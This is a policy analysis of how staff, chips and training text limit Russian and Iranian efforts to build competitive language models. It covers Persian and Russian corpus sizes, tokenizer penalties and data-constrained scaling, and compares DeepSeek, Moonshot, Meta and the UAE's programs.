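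Public software has nevertheless made much of the older know-how easy to obtain. Around 2022, dozens of people worked for a year to build the training software, tokenizer and text collection for BLOOM, an open model about the size of OPT-175B. Hugging Face, which started that project, now thinks two or three people could pre-train a Llama 3. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes one researcher who followed an open recipe and reproduced the main stages of post-training on a single machine within weeks. Pluralis is an AI company, so this researcher was probably not a beginner. Still, Collins found no laser builder who could succeed by working from documents alone. AI agents that write training code may further reduce the work for a new team.

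Even unfamiliar chips need not be an obstacle if the manufacturer supplies the software. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports further training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, on 128 Huawei chips. The run used Huawei's training software and 50,000 examples, and it completed all 800 steps without skipping any. This is encouraging for a state that cannot buy Nvidia chips and wants to adapt an existing model. But it is weak evidence about training from scratch, since the largest K2-Horizon model needed 450,000 steps and 40 rewinds.

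### Putting a model to use

A state can train a good model and still be unable to offer it to many people. While a model answers, it keeps a working record of the conversation in the chip's memory, and the size of this record limits how many people the chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's engineers changed the network's design so that, in a conversation of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the memory its predecessor used for this record and about a quarter of the computation per token. They had to choose this design before training the model. A program without people who understand serving may therefore find out only after training that its model is expensive to run.

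A chat service also has to do many small jobs around each answer, such as deciding whether to search the web, writing the search query and giving the conversation a title. Developers often use a separate small model for these. DeepSeek trained the main model to do them, which saves time and means there is one less model to maintain. It also changed the format the model uses to call other programs, because the new format caused fewer errors. Engineers learn about such problems mostly from running a service with many users. Yandex and Sber already operate online services for millions of Russians, so they probably have more of this skill than a new state laboratory would.

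Reliability is harder in a service than in training. A training run that crashes can restart from a saved copy, and only the developer notices the delay. When a service fails, users notice within seconds, and a ministry that depends on the model for its daily work needs staff on call and a way to carry on without it.

Institutions also need to know what they want the model for. Hugging Face describes a typical failure in which a team gets access to a hundred chips for three months, trains a model because it can, and ends up with something nobody uses. It advises organisations to try an existing model first, and also to write tests for their own tasks and have their own specialists try the model. When Hugging Face's engineers talked to early versions of SmolLM3, they discovered a software fault that test scores had not revealed. It had deleted every system message from the training data. System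 messages are the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, and a government office's would contain its rules.

This knowledge belongs to the institution's own staff, such as the tax inspector who knows which exceptions matter. A state cannot acquire it by hiring an engineer from a leading AI company, and does not lose it when AI researchers emigrate. Public training records contain very little about how ministries or armies adopt models, so any estimate of the delay in adoption would be a guess. Compute-based forecasts of when a state will train a model do not include this delay.

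### How quickly experts copy one another

Imitations of AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's o1 appeared within months, which suggests that leaders' know-how is not very hard to transfer. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough itself speeds up imitators, because they now know it is possible and put more effort into it. The same happened with the laser. Most British scientists learned that the laser worked from a short note in *New Scientist*, which told them almost nothing about how to build one.

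The imitators were already experts, however. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which built RoseTTAFold in imitation of AlphaFold 2, had developed software for predicting protein structures for more than twenty years and had come second to DeepMind in the field's 2020 contest. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for its reasoning model R1. Both teams lacked some of the leaders' ideas but had the skill to test their own guesses quickly.

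The laser builders followed the same pattern. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, while less experienced groups struggled for much longer. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to work and gave up. Collins learned of this failure only through the interviews. AI developers rarely announce failed attempts to copy a rival, so the known cases make copying look easier than it is.

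Engineers at Russia's Sber have trained models from scratch and can probably use a published method within months if they have the compute to test it. There is little public evidence that Iran has a team with comparable experience. An Iranian program starting without that experience would first have to learn how to keep a long training run going, and could not expect to follow a breakthrough as fast as DeepSeek did.

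Stolen documents would help an experienced team most, for the same reason. The Canadian inventors of the laser gave the companies that bought their patent rights engineers' drawings and continuing advice, which suggests that they did not expect the drawings to be enough. Fuchs's description saved Soviet physicists from choosing a design, but they still had to do the engineering. Stolen AI files could be more useful than either the drawings or Fuchs's description. Training code works as it did for its owner if the thief has similar machines and the other programs it relies on. The parameters of a finished model are more useful still, because a state could run the model without knowing how it was trained, although it would need its own engineers to produce a successor.

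## Russian and Persian text: corpus counts and training experiments

Russia and Iran want models that work well in their own languages, so a shortage of text could hold them back even if they had enough chips and experienced staff. Engineers and software can bring know-how into a country, but every developer has the same amount of Persian web text to draw on.

### How much text there is

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Russian makes up 6.1% of it, according to the Common Crawl Foundation. Persian probably makes up about 0.5%, based on *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a cleaned collection built from Common Crawl with 12 Russian documents for every Persian one. This estimate is rough because cleaning may have removed more of one language than the other.

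The gap is narrower on the web as a whole. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, put Russian at 3.75% of all web pages and Persian at 0.86% in April 2026. Persian's share drops to 0.28% on the million most visited sites, while Russian's stays near 4%. Much of the Persian web may therefore be on little-visited sites, which crawlers are more likely to miss.

Cleaned collections give a better idea of what a developer can use. The largest include FineWeb2 and the second release of HPLT, a European academic project, described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025). Hugging Face has also extracted text from PDF files, which most web collections leave out.

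| Collection | Russian | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 (web pages) | 589 billion words | 40 billion words |
| HPLT v2 (web pages) | 541 billion words | 89 billion words |
| FinePDFs (PDF files) | 147 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |
| Matina (Persian only) | – | 73 billion tokens |

The two web collections roughly agree on Russian, but HPLT v2 has more than twice as much Persian. This is partly because HPLT also used older pages from the Internet Archive, which supplies an unusually large share of its Persian text. Double counting probably also contributes. HPLT v2 removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page saved in 2014 and again in 2018 can appear twice. The amount of distinct Persian text on the open web is probably between the two counts.

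Iranian researchers have tried to improve on the general collections. In *Matina*, Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier Persian collections for consisting mostly of news and blogs. They added hand-picked sites, social media posts, books and academic papers. Even so, 68% of Matina's tokens come from two existing multilingual collections, and books and papers supply only 9%. Many Persian books exist only as scans, and software that recognises printed Persian still makes many mistakes. Better recognition software could therefore add good Persian text that web crawlers will not find.

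The Persian text may also be dirtier. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) asked native or fluent speakers to inspect random documents from the project's third release. They found leftovers such as menus and cut-off sentences in an estimated 35–45% of Persian documents, against 4–9% of Russian. Some of this gap may come from stricter reviewers. When two people judged the Czech sample, one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other 1%.

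### Why the two languages take more tokens

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces. Its makers build the vocabulary by merging letter sequences that occur often in a sample of text. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that if the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while rarer sequences stay in short pieces. Users of the finished model cannot change how it splits text.

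*GigaChat Family* compares the GigaChat team's candidate tokenizers with those of other developers. The table gives the average number of characters per token, so higher is better. The comparison does not cover Persian, but Arabic uses nearly the same alphabet and gives a rough idea.

| Tokenizer | English | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.62 | 2.04 | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.42 | 2.39 | 1.11 |
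| Qwen2 | 4.50 | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Llama 3 | 4.62 | 3.02 | 2.60 |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 | 3.40 | 3.07 |
| GigaChat (best candidate) | 4.47 | 4.18 | 3.34 |

GPT-4 needed 2.3 times as many tokens for a Russian text as for its English translation when the two had about the same number of characters. GPT-4o needs 1.4 times as many, and GigaChat needs almost the same number for both. DeepSeek-V2's tokenizer split Arabic into nearly one token per letter.

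Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, counted tokens for 120 short explanations of programming errors in six languages. The Arabic versions took 1.44 times as many tokens as the English ones with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 1.70 times with Qwen2.5's and 3.86 times with the tokenizer of Mistral-7B, an older French model. The ratios may be higher for ordinary Arabic prose, because the translators left Python's error names in English.

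Extra tokens make a model more expensive to run, because it does the same amount of work for each token. They also reduce how much text it can read at once. Arabic takes 1.44 tokens for every token of equivalent English, so a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens can read only as much Arabic as would take about 89,000 tokens in English.

Extra tokens add less to training compute than some estimates suggest. Developers cut training text into windows of a fixed length, so for a model of a given size, twice the tokens take about twice the compute. *The Token Tax* (2025) gives an example in which a language needs twice as many tokens and training costs four times as much, but this assumes that the cost grows with the square of the text's length.

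Suppose Persian has the same 1.44-fold penalty as Arabic, required compute falls threefold a year, and the budget stays flat. A program that trained only on Persian would then wait four months longer. If Persian made up a quarter of its text, the extra wait would be about five weeks.

A state can also avoid most of this penalty. A team that trains from scratch can build its own tokenizer, as Sber's did, and a team that adapts an existing model can extend the vocabulary. In *Persian-Phi* (2025), researchers adapting a small Microsoft model built a 5,000-piece vocabulary from Persian Wikipedia and added the pieces its tokenizer lacked. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites an earlier finding that giving neglected languages a larger share of the vocabulary cuts their tokens per word by 15–30%.

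### The largest model each language could support

How large a model can a language support on its own? A common rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla work is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer can also use the same text more than once. With U unique tokens read four times, the largest model has

N = 4U / 20 = U / 5 parameters,

and by the rule of six its training takes 6 × (U/5) × 4U = 4.8 × U² FLOP.

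Calculating U requires converting the published sizes into tokens. HPLT v2 has 3.9 trillion characters of Russian and 455 billion of Persian. Using GPT-4o's rate for Russian, and its rate for Arabic for the Persian text, these convert to 1.15 trillion and 148 billion tokens. FineWeb2's sizes are in bytes. Russian and Persian letters take two bytes each and spaces take one, so an average of 1.8 bytes per character is a fair guess.

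| Text | Unique tokens | Tokens in four readings | Largest model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian, FineWeb2 | 55 billion | 220 billion | 11 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Persian, HPLT v2 | 148 billion | 590 billion | 30 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Russian, FineWeb2 | 950 billion | 3.8 trillion | 190 billion parameters | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Russian, HPLT v2 | 1.15 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 230 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

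Text from PDFs would add roughly a tenth to HPLT v2's unique tokens in either language.

Because compute grows with the square of U, the gap between the languages is much wider in compute than in text. A thousand H800 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would finish the larger Persian run in three days and the larger Russian run in six months. Training on Russian alone could therefore use the whole budget of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier catch-up example, while training on Persian alone could use less than a twentieth of it. A state that trained only on Persian would wait about 5.4 years in that example instead of 2.4, and more chips would hardly help.

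Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 640 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, HPLT v2's Persian text would support a model with less than 1 billion active parameters, and its Russian text would support one with about 7 billion.

Strict filtering shrinks the supply further. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, lists Russian and Persian among 20 languages with enough text for the developers to keep only the best 10% or 33% of documents. A third of FineWeb2's Persian text would be 18 billion tokens, enough to train a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters under the rule of 20.

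### What happens when a model rereads its text

The figure of four readings comes from Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). With a fixed compute budget, up to four readings of the same text were almost as good as new text. After that, each further reading helped less. They summarised the results in a formula for D, the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

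D = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4)))

Here r is the number of extra readings after the first. With three extra readings, D is 3.7 times U, so the repeated text loses only 7% of its value. Forty readings in total raise D to 15 times U, and further readings cannot raise it above about 16 times U. Persian text could therefore support somewhat larger models than the table shows, but the compute needed would rise rapidly.

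Sber's engineers also repeat text, some kinds more than others. In training the open GigaChat base model, they used web pages 1.3 times on average, books and articles twice, program code almost six times and a small stock of synthetic text nine times. They repeated the material they valued most, and a Persian program could do the same.

### How much other languages help

Serious developers train Persian and Russian models on other languages as well. A model can apply what it learned in one language to another, which researchers call transfer. In the largest study of transfer, Google's *ATLAS* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. Transfer was generally strongest between languages that shared a script or belonged to the same family. Persian belongs to the same broad family as English and Russian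 but shares its script with Arabic and Urdu, which may limit how much it gains from English and Russian text.

*ATLAS* also estimates that to serve twice as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total, which roughly doubles the compute. Each language then needs only 83% as much text, because text in the other languages makes up the difference. If this held for each doubling from one language to eight, a developer could reach the same quality in Persian with 57% as much Persian text and about 7.5 times as much compute. That might suit a country that has chips but little text, but Iran is short of both.

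These are averages over many languages, and the benefit for a particular language depends on which others are in the training data. Russian seems to be a good one to include. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared models with 1.1 billion parameters trained on many languages plus a large amount of English, Russian or both. The mix of English and Russian gave the best predictions in most languages. An Iranian developer could download the same Russian text as a developer in Russia.

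Translation is another way to add to a small supply of text. Oepen and colleagues are machine-translating very good English documents into languages that lack training text. A model can get Persian explanations of physics this way, but it can't learn how Iranians write to one another, and the translation errors become part of its training text.

### What leading models can already do in Russian and Persian

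Tests of foreign models help separate the skills that need native text from those that transfer. The Russian test set MERA includes tasks from the Russian-language paper of the state school-leaving exam and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. *GigaChat Family* reports the following scores.

| Model | Subject questions | School-leaving exam | MERA overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 54% | 68% |
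| DeepSeek V3 | 88% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 46% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 32% | 60% |
| Human comparison group | 80% | 70% | 85% |

All five models, though not built for Russian, beat the human group on subject knowledge but scored well below it on the exam, which tests the finer points of the language. Sber's best model at the time scored 58% on the exam, more than any of the five but still below the human group. Sber has an interest in the results, and MERA's lead author also supervises research for the GigaChat team.

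Small models show a sharper split between mathematics and factual knowledge. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 70% on hard mathematics problems but only 37% on RUBQ, a Russian quiz of general facts. The open GigaChat model scored 46% in mathematics and 68% on the quiz. Its Russian training text may not be the only reason for its higher quiz score, because its 20 billion total parameters give it more room to store facts.

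The gap between Russian and English seems to be much smaller in larger models. On MMLU, a long-established test of school and university subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11 percentage points lower in Russian than in English, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 8 points lower. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the description Sber published with its largest open model, gives smaller gaps for two much larger Chinese models, 4 points for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 and 7 points for Qwen3-235B. On the quiz, DeepSeek V3 scored 79% and Qwen3-235B scored 66%. All of these models are more than a year and a half old, so the gaps in current ones are probably smaller.

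Two studies found the same pattern in Persian. *PersianMedQA* (2025) collected more than 20,000 multiple-choice questions from Iranian national medical exams. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 83% of them correctly in Persian and 81% in English translation. Some questions could be answered only in Persian because the translation lost details of Iranian life or medical practice.

*We Politely Insist* (2025) tested language models on the Persian custom of taarof, in which, for example, a guest is supposed to insist on paying after the host insists there is no need. In 450 scenes checked by native speakers, five leading models were 40–48% less accurate than native speakers when the situation called for taarof. Additional training on examples of the custom improved the models considerably, so a modest amount of well-chosen native text can teach a skill that models did not learn from trillions of tokens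 of general text.

A shortage of Persian text is unlikely to delay an Iranian program much in mathematics, programming or science, because its models can learn these from English text and code, then answer in Persian. The shortage matters more for natural style, humour, local law and everyday knowledge of the country. An Iranian model would have to be good at these to beat foreign models among Iranian users.

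### The makeup of Sber's corpus

Sber's choices support this division. The web text for the open GigaChat base model came to 4.4 trillion tokens, of which 64% were English, 26% Russian, 8% Portuguese and 2% Arabic, with traces of Kazakh and Uzbek. The Russian text came to about 1.2 trillion tokens, roughly as much as all the Russian in HPLT v2. The team had probably used most of the good Russian text that is easy to find, but it still used more than twice as much English.

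Books and academic articles added 630 billion tokens, program code 230 billion, and synthetic text only 9 billion. For mathematics, the engineers started from existing problems and had a model write new ones. The model then solved each problem several times, and the engineers kept the ones on which enough of the answers agreed. This method needs no human graders, but it lets through any mistake the model makes consistently.

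The later GigaChat 3 models rely on synthetic text far more. Their corpus covers ten languages and includes about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, some 600 times as many as before and almost five times the Russian web text of the earlier model. Sber lists several kinds:

- questions and answers that a model wrote from existing texts
- notes that a model added inside texts
- structured data that a model wrote by working backwards from a finished answer to the request
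- millions of problems with solutions in mathematics and competitive programming
- tests that check whether a program or an argument is correct

Questions and notes based on a Russian book reuse it without repeating it word for word. They can help a model retain the book's content, but they can't add facts that no source contains. The mathematics and programming problems need no Russian source. Sber's corpus has therefore grown mostly where the supply of Russian text was never the limit.

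An Iranian developer could copy this approach with a good enough model to write the text and enough compute to run it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 30 billion active parameters would need 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to write 5.5 trillion tokens. That is three times what the largest Persian-only training run in the table would need, and chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

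### Data that money and crawlers don't easily supply

Post-training needs far less text, but people have to write or check it. One open GigaChat model used 250,000 post-training items. About a third covered general knowledge, 16% science, 16% calling other programs, and only 3%, or about 7,500 items, business-specific material. A few dozen specialists could write those 7,500 in a few months if each finished several a day.

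Some of those specialists are easy to find, such as an accountant in Tehran who can explain Iranian tax rules, but someone who can judge an answer about training cluster design may well have emigrated. Developers now use models for part of the checking. For GigaChat 3.1, Sber used models to grade both the example dialogues and the pairs of better and worse answers, with a different grader for each kind of task.

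Developers learn from conversations with users what people ask for and where the model fails. Sber offers GigaChat free on the web and through Telegram, so it has a steady supply of these conversations. It built the preference pairs for version 3.1 from the preview version's mistakes, so they target the model's actual weaknesses. A state laboratory without a popular service would have to pay people to invent conversations, which tend to be tidier than real ones.

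Restrictions on foreign services can help domestic developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in Russia or Iran. Some people there get around this, but others turn to a local service, whose developer then learns from how they use it. The same restrictions make it harder for developers to use the best foreign models to write or grade training data, so they have to depend on open-weight models or unofficial accounts.

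Reinforcement learning tasks with checkable answers transfer well between languages. A program, for example, passes or fails its tests whatever language the instructions are in. Tasks drawn from office work transfer less well. Training a model to handle Russian customs declarations requires realistic forms, a working copy of the software that processes them, and someone who knows which answers the authorities accept. English data does not include these, and a foreign company that does no business in Russia will not supply them.

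Military and industrial records are the one kind of data where a state has an advantage. Foreign developers can't download Russian drone footage from Ukraine or the maintenance logs of an Iranian refinery. Such records can make a model better at recognising targets or predicting breakdowns, but they are unlikely to improve its general reasoning. They are also hard to use, because agencies guard their files from one another and older records may exist only on paper. In Iran, poor text recognition for Persian makes paper records harder to digitise. Engineers with the right security clearance may be even scarcer than engineers in general.

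### Censorship

Censorship affects both what people write and what a developer may use. Russians and Iranians who fear prosecution avoid some subjects in public, and their governments have blocked major foreign social networks. Common Crawl does not collect discussions that move from open websites to private channels. The companies that run domestic networks may still have the text, so a state program could have better data on some of its own language than a foreign developer does.

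The loss of text is probably small for Russian. In HPLT v2, 65% of the Russian documents come from addresses ending in .ru, 5% from Ukrainian addresses and 2% from Belarusian. Even excluding every document from outside .ru would leave enough text to train a model of 150 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. A similar exclusion could hurt Persian more, because there is less Persian text and many Persian speakers who write freely live abroad.

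Censorship adds work for the developer after pre-training. A model trained on foreign news can reproduce it, so the developer has to train the model not to, or put a filter in front of it. GigaChat's paid interface has what the team calls a censorship filter, meant to block harmful content. Such a filter takes staff time and makes the model less useful on history and current affairs, but it has little effect on the model's ability to write software.

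Blocking the internet does not deprive a program of public text once someone has copied it. The Persian part of FineWeb2 is 305 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

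## Comparing developers with different mixes of staff and chips

A developer can copy a text collection in hours, but building a team or a large stock of chips takes years, and few developers have both. Chinese laboratories have experienced staff but far fewer chips than their American rivals. Meta had plenty of chips when its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, and it then spent heavily on hiring. The United Arab Emirates had money for staff and chips but few experts of its own. These developers differ in other ways too, so no comparison isolates the effect of staff. The comparisons still give a rough idea of how much each shortage holds a developer back, which matters for Russia and Iran because they are short of both staff and chips.

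### Chinese laboratories

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier when it came out in April 2026. CAISI used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

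The gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 depended on the kind of task. They scored within a few points of each other in competition mathematics. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's own published results would put the lag at only about two months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came closer in July. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and found that American models had reached that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models give a lag of 6.1 months. Catching up with the best American model at the time, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, would take longer. The Chinese trend line reaches that model's estimated level in March 2027,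 11 months after its release.

Kimi K3 did better on other tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked it third on its index, only three points below the leader (*Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). On that index, scaling01 puts the lag at less than two months. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60% of it uses private questions or answers. The gap between the overall leader and the best model from developers that release their weights, now Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Chinese models seem to do best on public tests, so the eight-month estimate, which draws partly on private tests, is probably safer.

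A shortage of chips could account for a lag of this length. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Suppose both sides' compute grows fivefold a year, as frontier training compute has done. If required compute falls threefold a year, the catch-up formula puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute

ln(10) / ln(3 × 5) = 0.85 years

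behind, or about ten months. At a tenfold yearly fall, the lag is seven months. The measured lags of roughly five to eight months therefore leave little room for a handicap from less skilled staff. This is only a rough check, because DeepSeek and Moonshot do not disclose their total compute spending, and both may have learned from American models' outputs. If the true gap is threefold, chips explain only five months at the slower rate.

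DeepSeek's staff studied and worked mostly in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose universities or employers it identified, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year. A Hoover Institution update (2026) covers 356 people credited on seven papers and finds that almost the same share, 53.5%, had been only at Chinese institutions.

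Foreign experience seems to be more common among DeepSeek's core researchers. Only 10 of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers have purely Chinese careers on record. Researchers with American experience also have the highest average citation count, at 4,108. Chinese universities can supply most of a strong laboratory's staff, but DeepSeek also benefited from people who had worked abroad.

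Both studies rely on OpenAlex, which can confuse people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek authors whose current employers include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which suggests that some of the career histories belong to other people.

The Hoover Institution also reports that 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as an American failure to keep talent. But this sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in the United States to work for OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

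Pay is one likely reason China loses AI researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for purchasing power, the US salaries are still about twice as high. China can lose many researchers and still staff several laboratories because it educates more top AI researchers than any other country. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in late 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier.

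These laboratories also have far more people than the minimum needed to train a model. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 148 people under research and engineering and another 30 under data annotation. Staying within months of the frontier seems to take well over a hundred people.

### Whether talent can offset a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference through skill. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, but each of these narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

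Epoch AI doubts that followers will invent faster than leaders. A shortage of chips pushes followers to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more, and Google and OpenAI produced the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Leaders and followers also copy each other, since leading companies read DeepSeek's papers and researchers move between the two groups. The clearest advantage for followers is training on a stronger model's outputs, which Epoch AI guesses narrows the gap several-fold but not tenfold.

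Several steps of this argument are weak. Epoch AI judges copying and training on a stronger model's outputs separately against the whole tenfold gap, but the savings from the two can multiply. If copying halved the compute a follower needed and training on outputs cut the remainder to a quarter, the follower would need an eighth of the original compute, unless the savings overlapped.

The evidence on copying is also indirect. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this result is hard to convert into an amount of compute.

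The origin of major inventions is also weak evidence of whether staff or chips matter more. The Transformer took little compute to develop, so Google may have invented it because it employed the right people. But companies with the most chips also tend to hire the best researchers, so their effects are hard to separate.

Even if the argument is right, it concerns who can lead. DeepSeek and Moonshot are only months behind the American leaders, and a state that wants to match today's models could accept that position. The harder question for Russia or Iran is how a developer without staff like DeepSeek's would perform. Meta's experience gives part of the answer, though Epoch AI wrote in April that it was still too early to judge Meta's hiring spree.

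### Meta's new team

Meta had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The models disappointed many users, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest one, Behemoth. A lack of chips can't explain this, and neither can a lack of experience at the company, since Meta had trained Llama 3 the year before.

That summer Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A year later Wang was still leading the effort, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026).

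The division released its first model, Muse Spark, after nine months. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed it fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter article *Life After Llama* describes it as weaker in coding and in tasks that require a model to act on its own. An update in July scored eight points higher than the model had three months earlier, but was still nine points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

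Muse Wonder followed in October 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it "brings us to the frontier", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The trade publication LeMagIT, in *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), found its scores level with those of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but no better than those of Claude Opus 5.5. Meta is further behind on Artificial Analysis' rebuilt index. The table combines the index's October results with November results from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

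| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | – |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | $0.60 |

Meta has returned to the group just behind the leaders. Its Muse Wonder model scored slightly below the best model from Moonshot, a start-up with far less money. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher than Muse Wonder and cost less than a fifth as much per task. Muse Wonder Full, Meta's companion model, had the best result of any model on one of the index's nine tests, but in October no Meta model scored above Gemini's 50 overall.

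The improvement came from more than hiring. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a fourteen-month overhaul in which it rebuilt its software from scratch and trained the new models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta attributes part of the gain on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models. Because Meta added compute and better staff over the same period, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

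Meta's experience suggests a minimum timeline for a state AI program. Meta had the chips, could hire from every rival and already employed people who had trained large models. It still needed nine months to produce a competitive model, and it had not caught up with the leaders after more than a year. A government that acquired a large cluster without Meta's experienced staff or ability to hire from rivals should expect to need longer.

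### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates started with much less expertise than Meta. Abu Dhabi founded the Technology Innovation Institute in 2020, staffed it largely with foreign researchers, and had a widely used open-weight model, Falcon 40B, about three years later. In September 2023 the institute released Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. By the rule of six, the training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

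Falcon 180B was probably the best open-weight base model of its time. It beat Meta's Llama 2 70B by just over a point on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and on most tests it fell between OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then about ten months old, and GPT-4. But it used 4.5 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. If the two models were equally good, Meta's advantage in developer efficiency would be about 4.5, close to the 4.8 that Mertens and colleagues estimate for Meta over small developers. A single pair of models is weak evidence, since the Falcon team may have chosen an inefficient size for its model.

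The K2 Team works at a separate Abu Dhabi institution, an AI university. Its largest K2-Horizon model used about half as much compute as Falcon 180B had three years earlier, while the compute used by frontier models grew about fivefold a year. Artificial Analysis's October 2026 list of the best open-weight models included only Chinese ones. The Emirates have learned to train good models but have not caught up with the leaders.

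Staff may not be the main reason, because American companies such as OpenAI are to use much of the computing capacity Abu Dhabi has announced since 2025. National chip totals therefore overstate the capacity Emirati teams have for training.

Iran and Russia could not easily repeat this approach. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the Emirates' population, and the country offers high salaries, no income tax and long-term visas. The K2 Team's university also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley for researchers who did not want to move. A Russian or Iranian state institute that tried to do the same would face sanctions. The Emirates could also rent chips from Amazon, and the American government has since approved large chip exports to the country.

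### What AI researchers said in 2022

Surveys once suggested that people were a tighter limit than chips almost everywhere in AI. In mid-2022 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States. It published its report in 2023. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, give detailed results from more than 500 full or partial responses:

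- 90% rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, against 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.
- If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy compute.
- 43% had never rejected a project because they lacked compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

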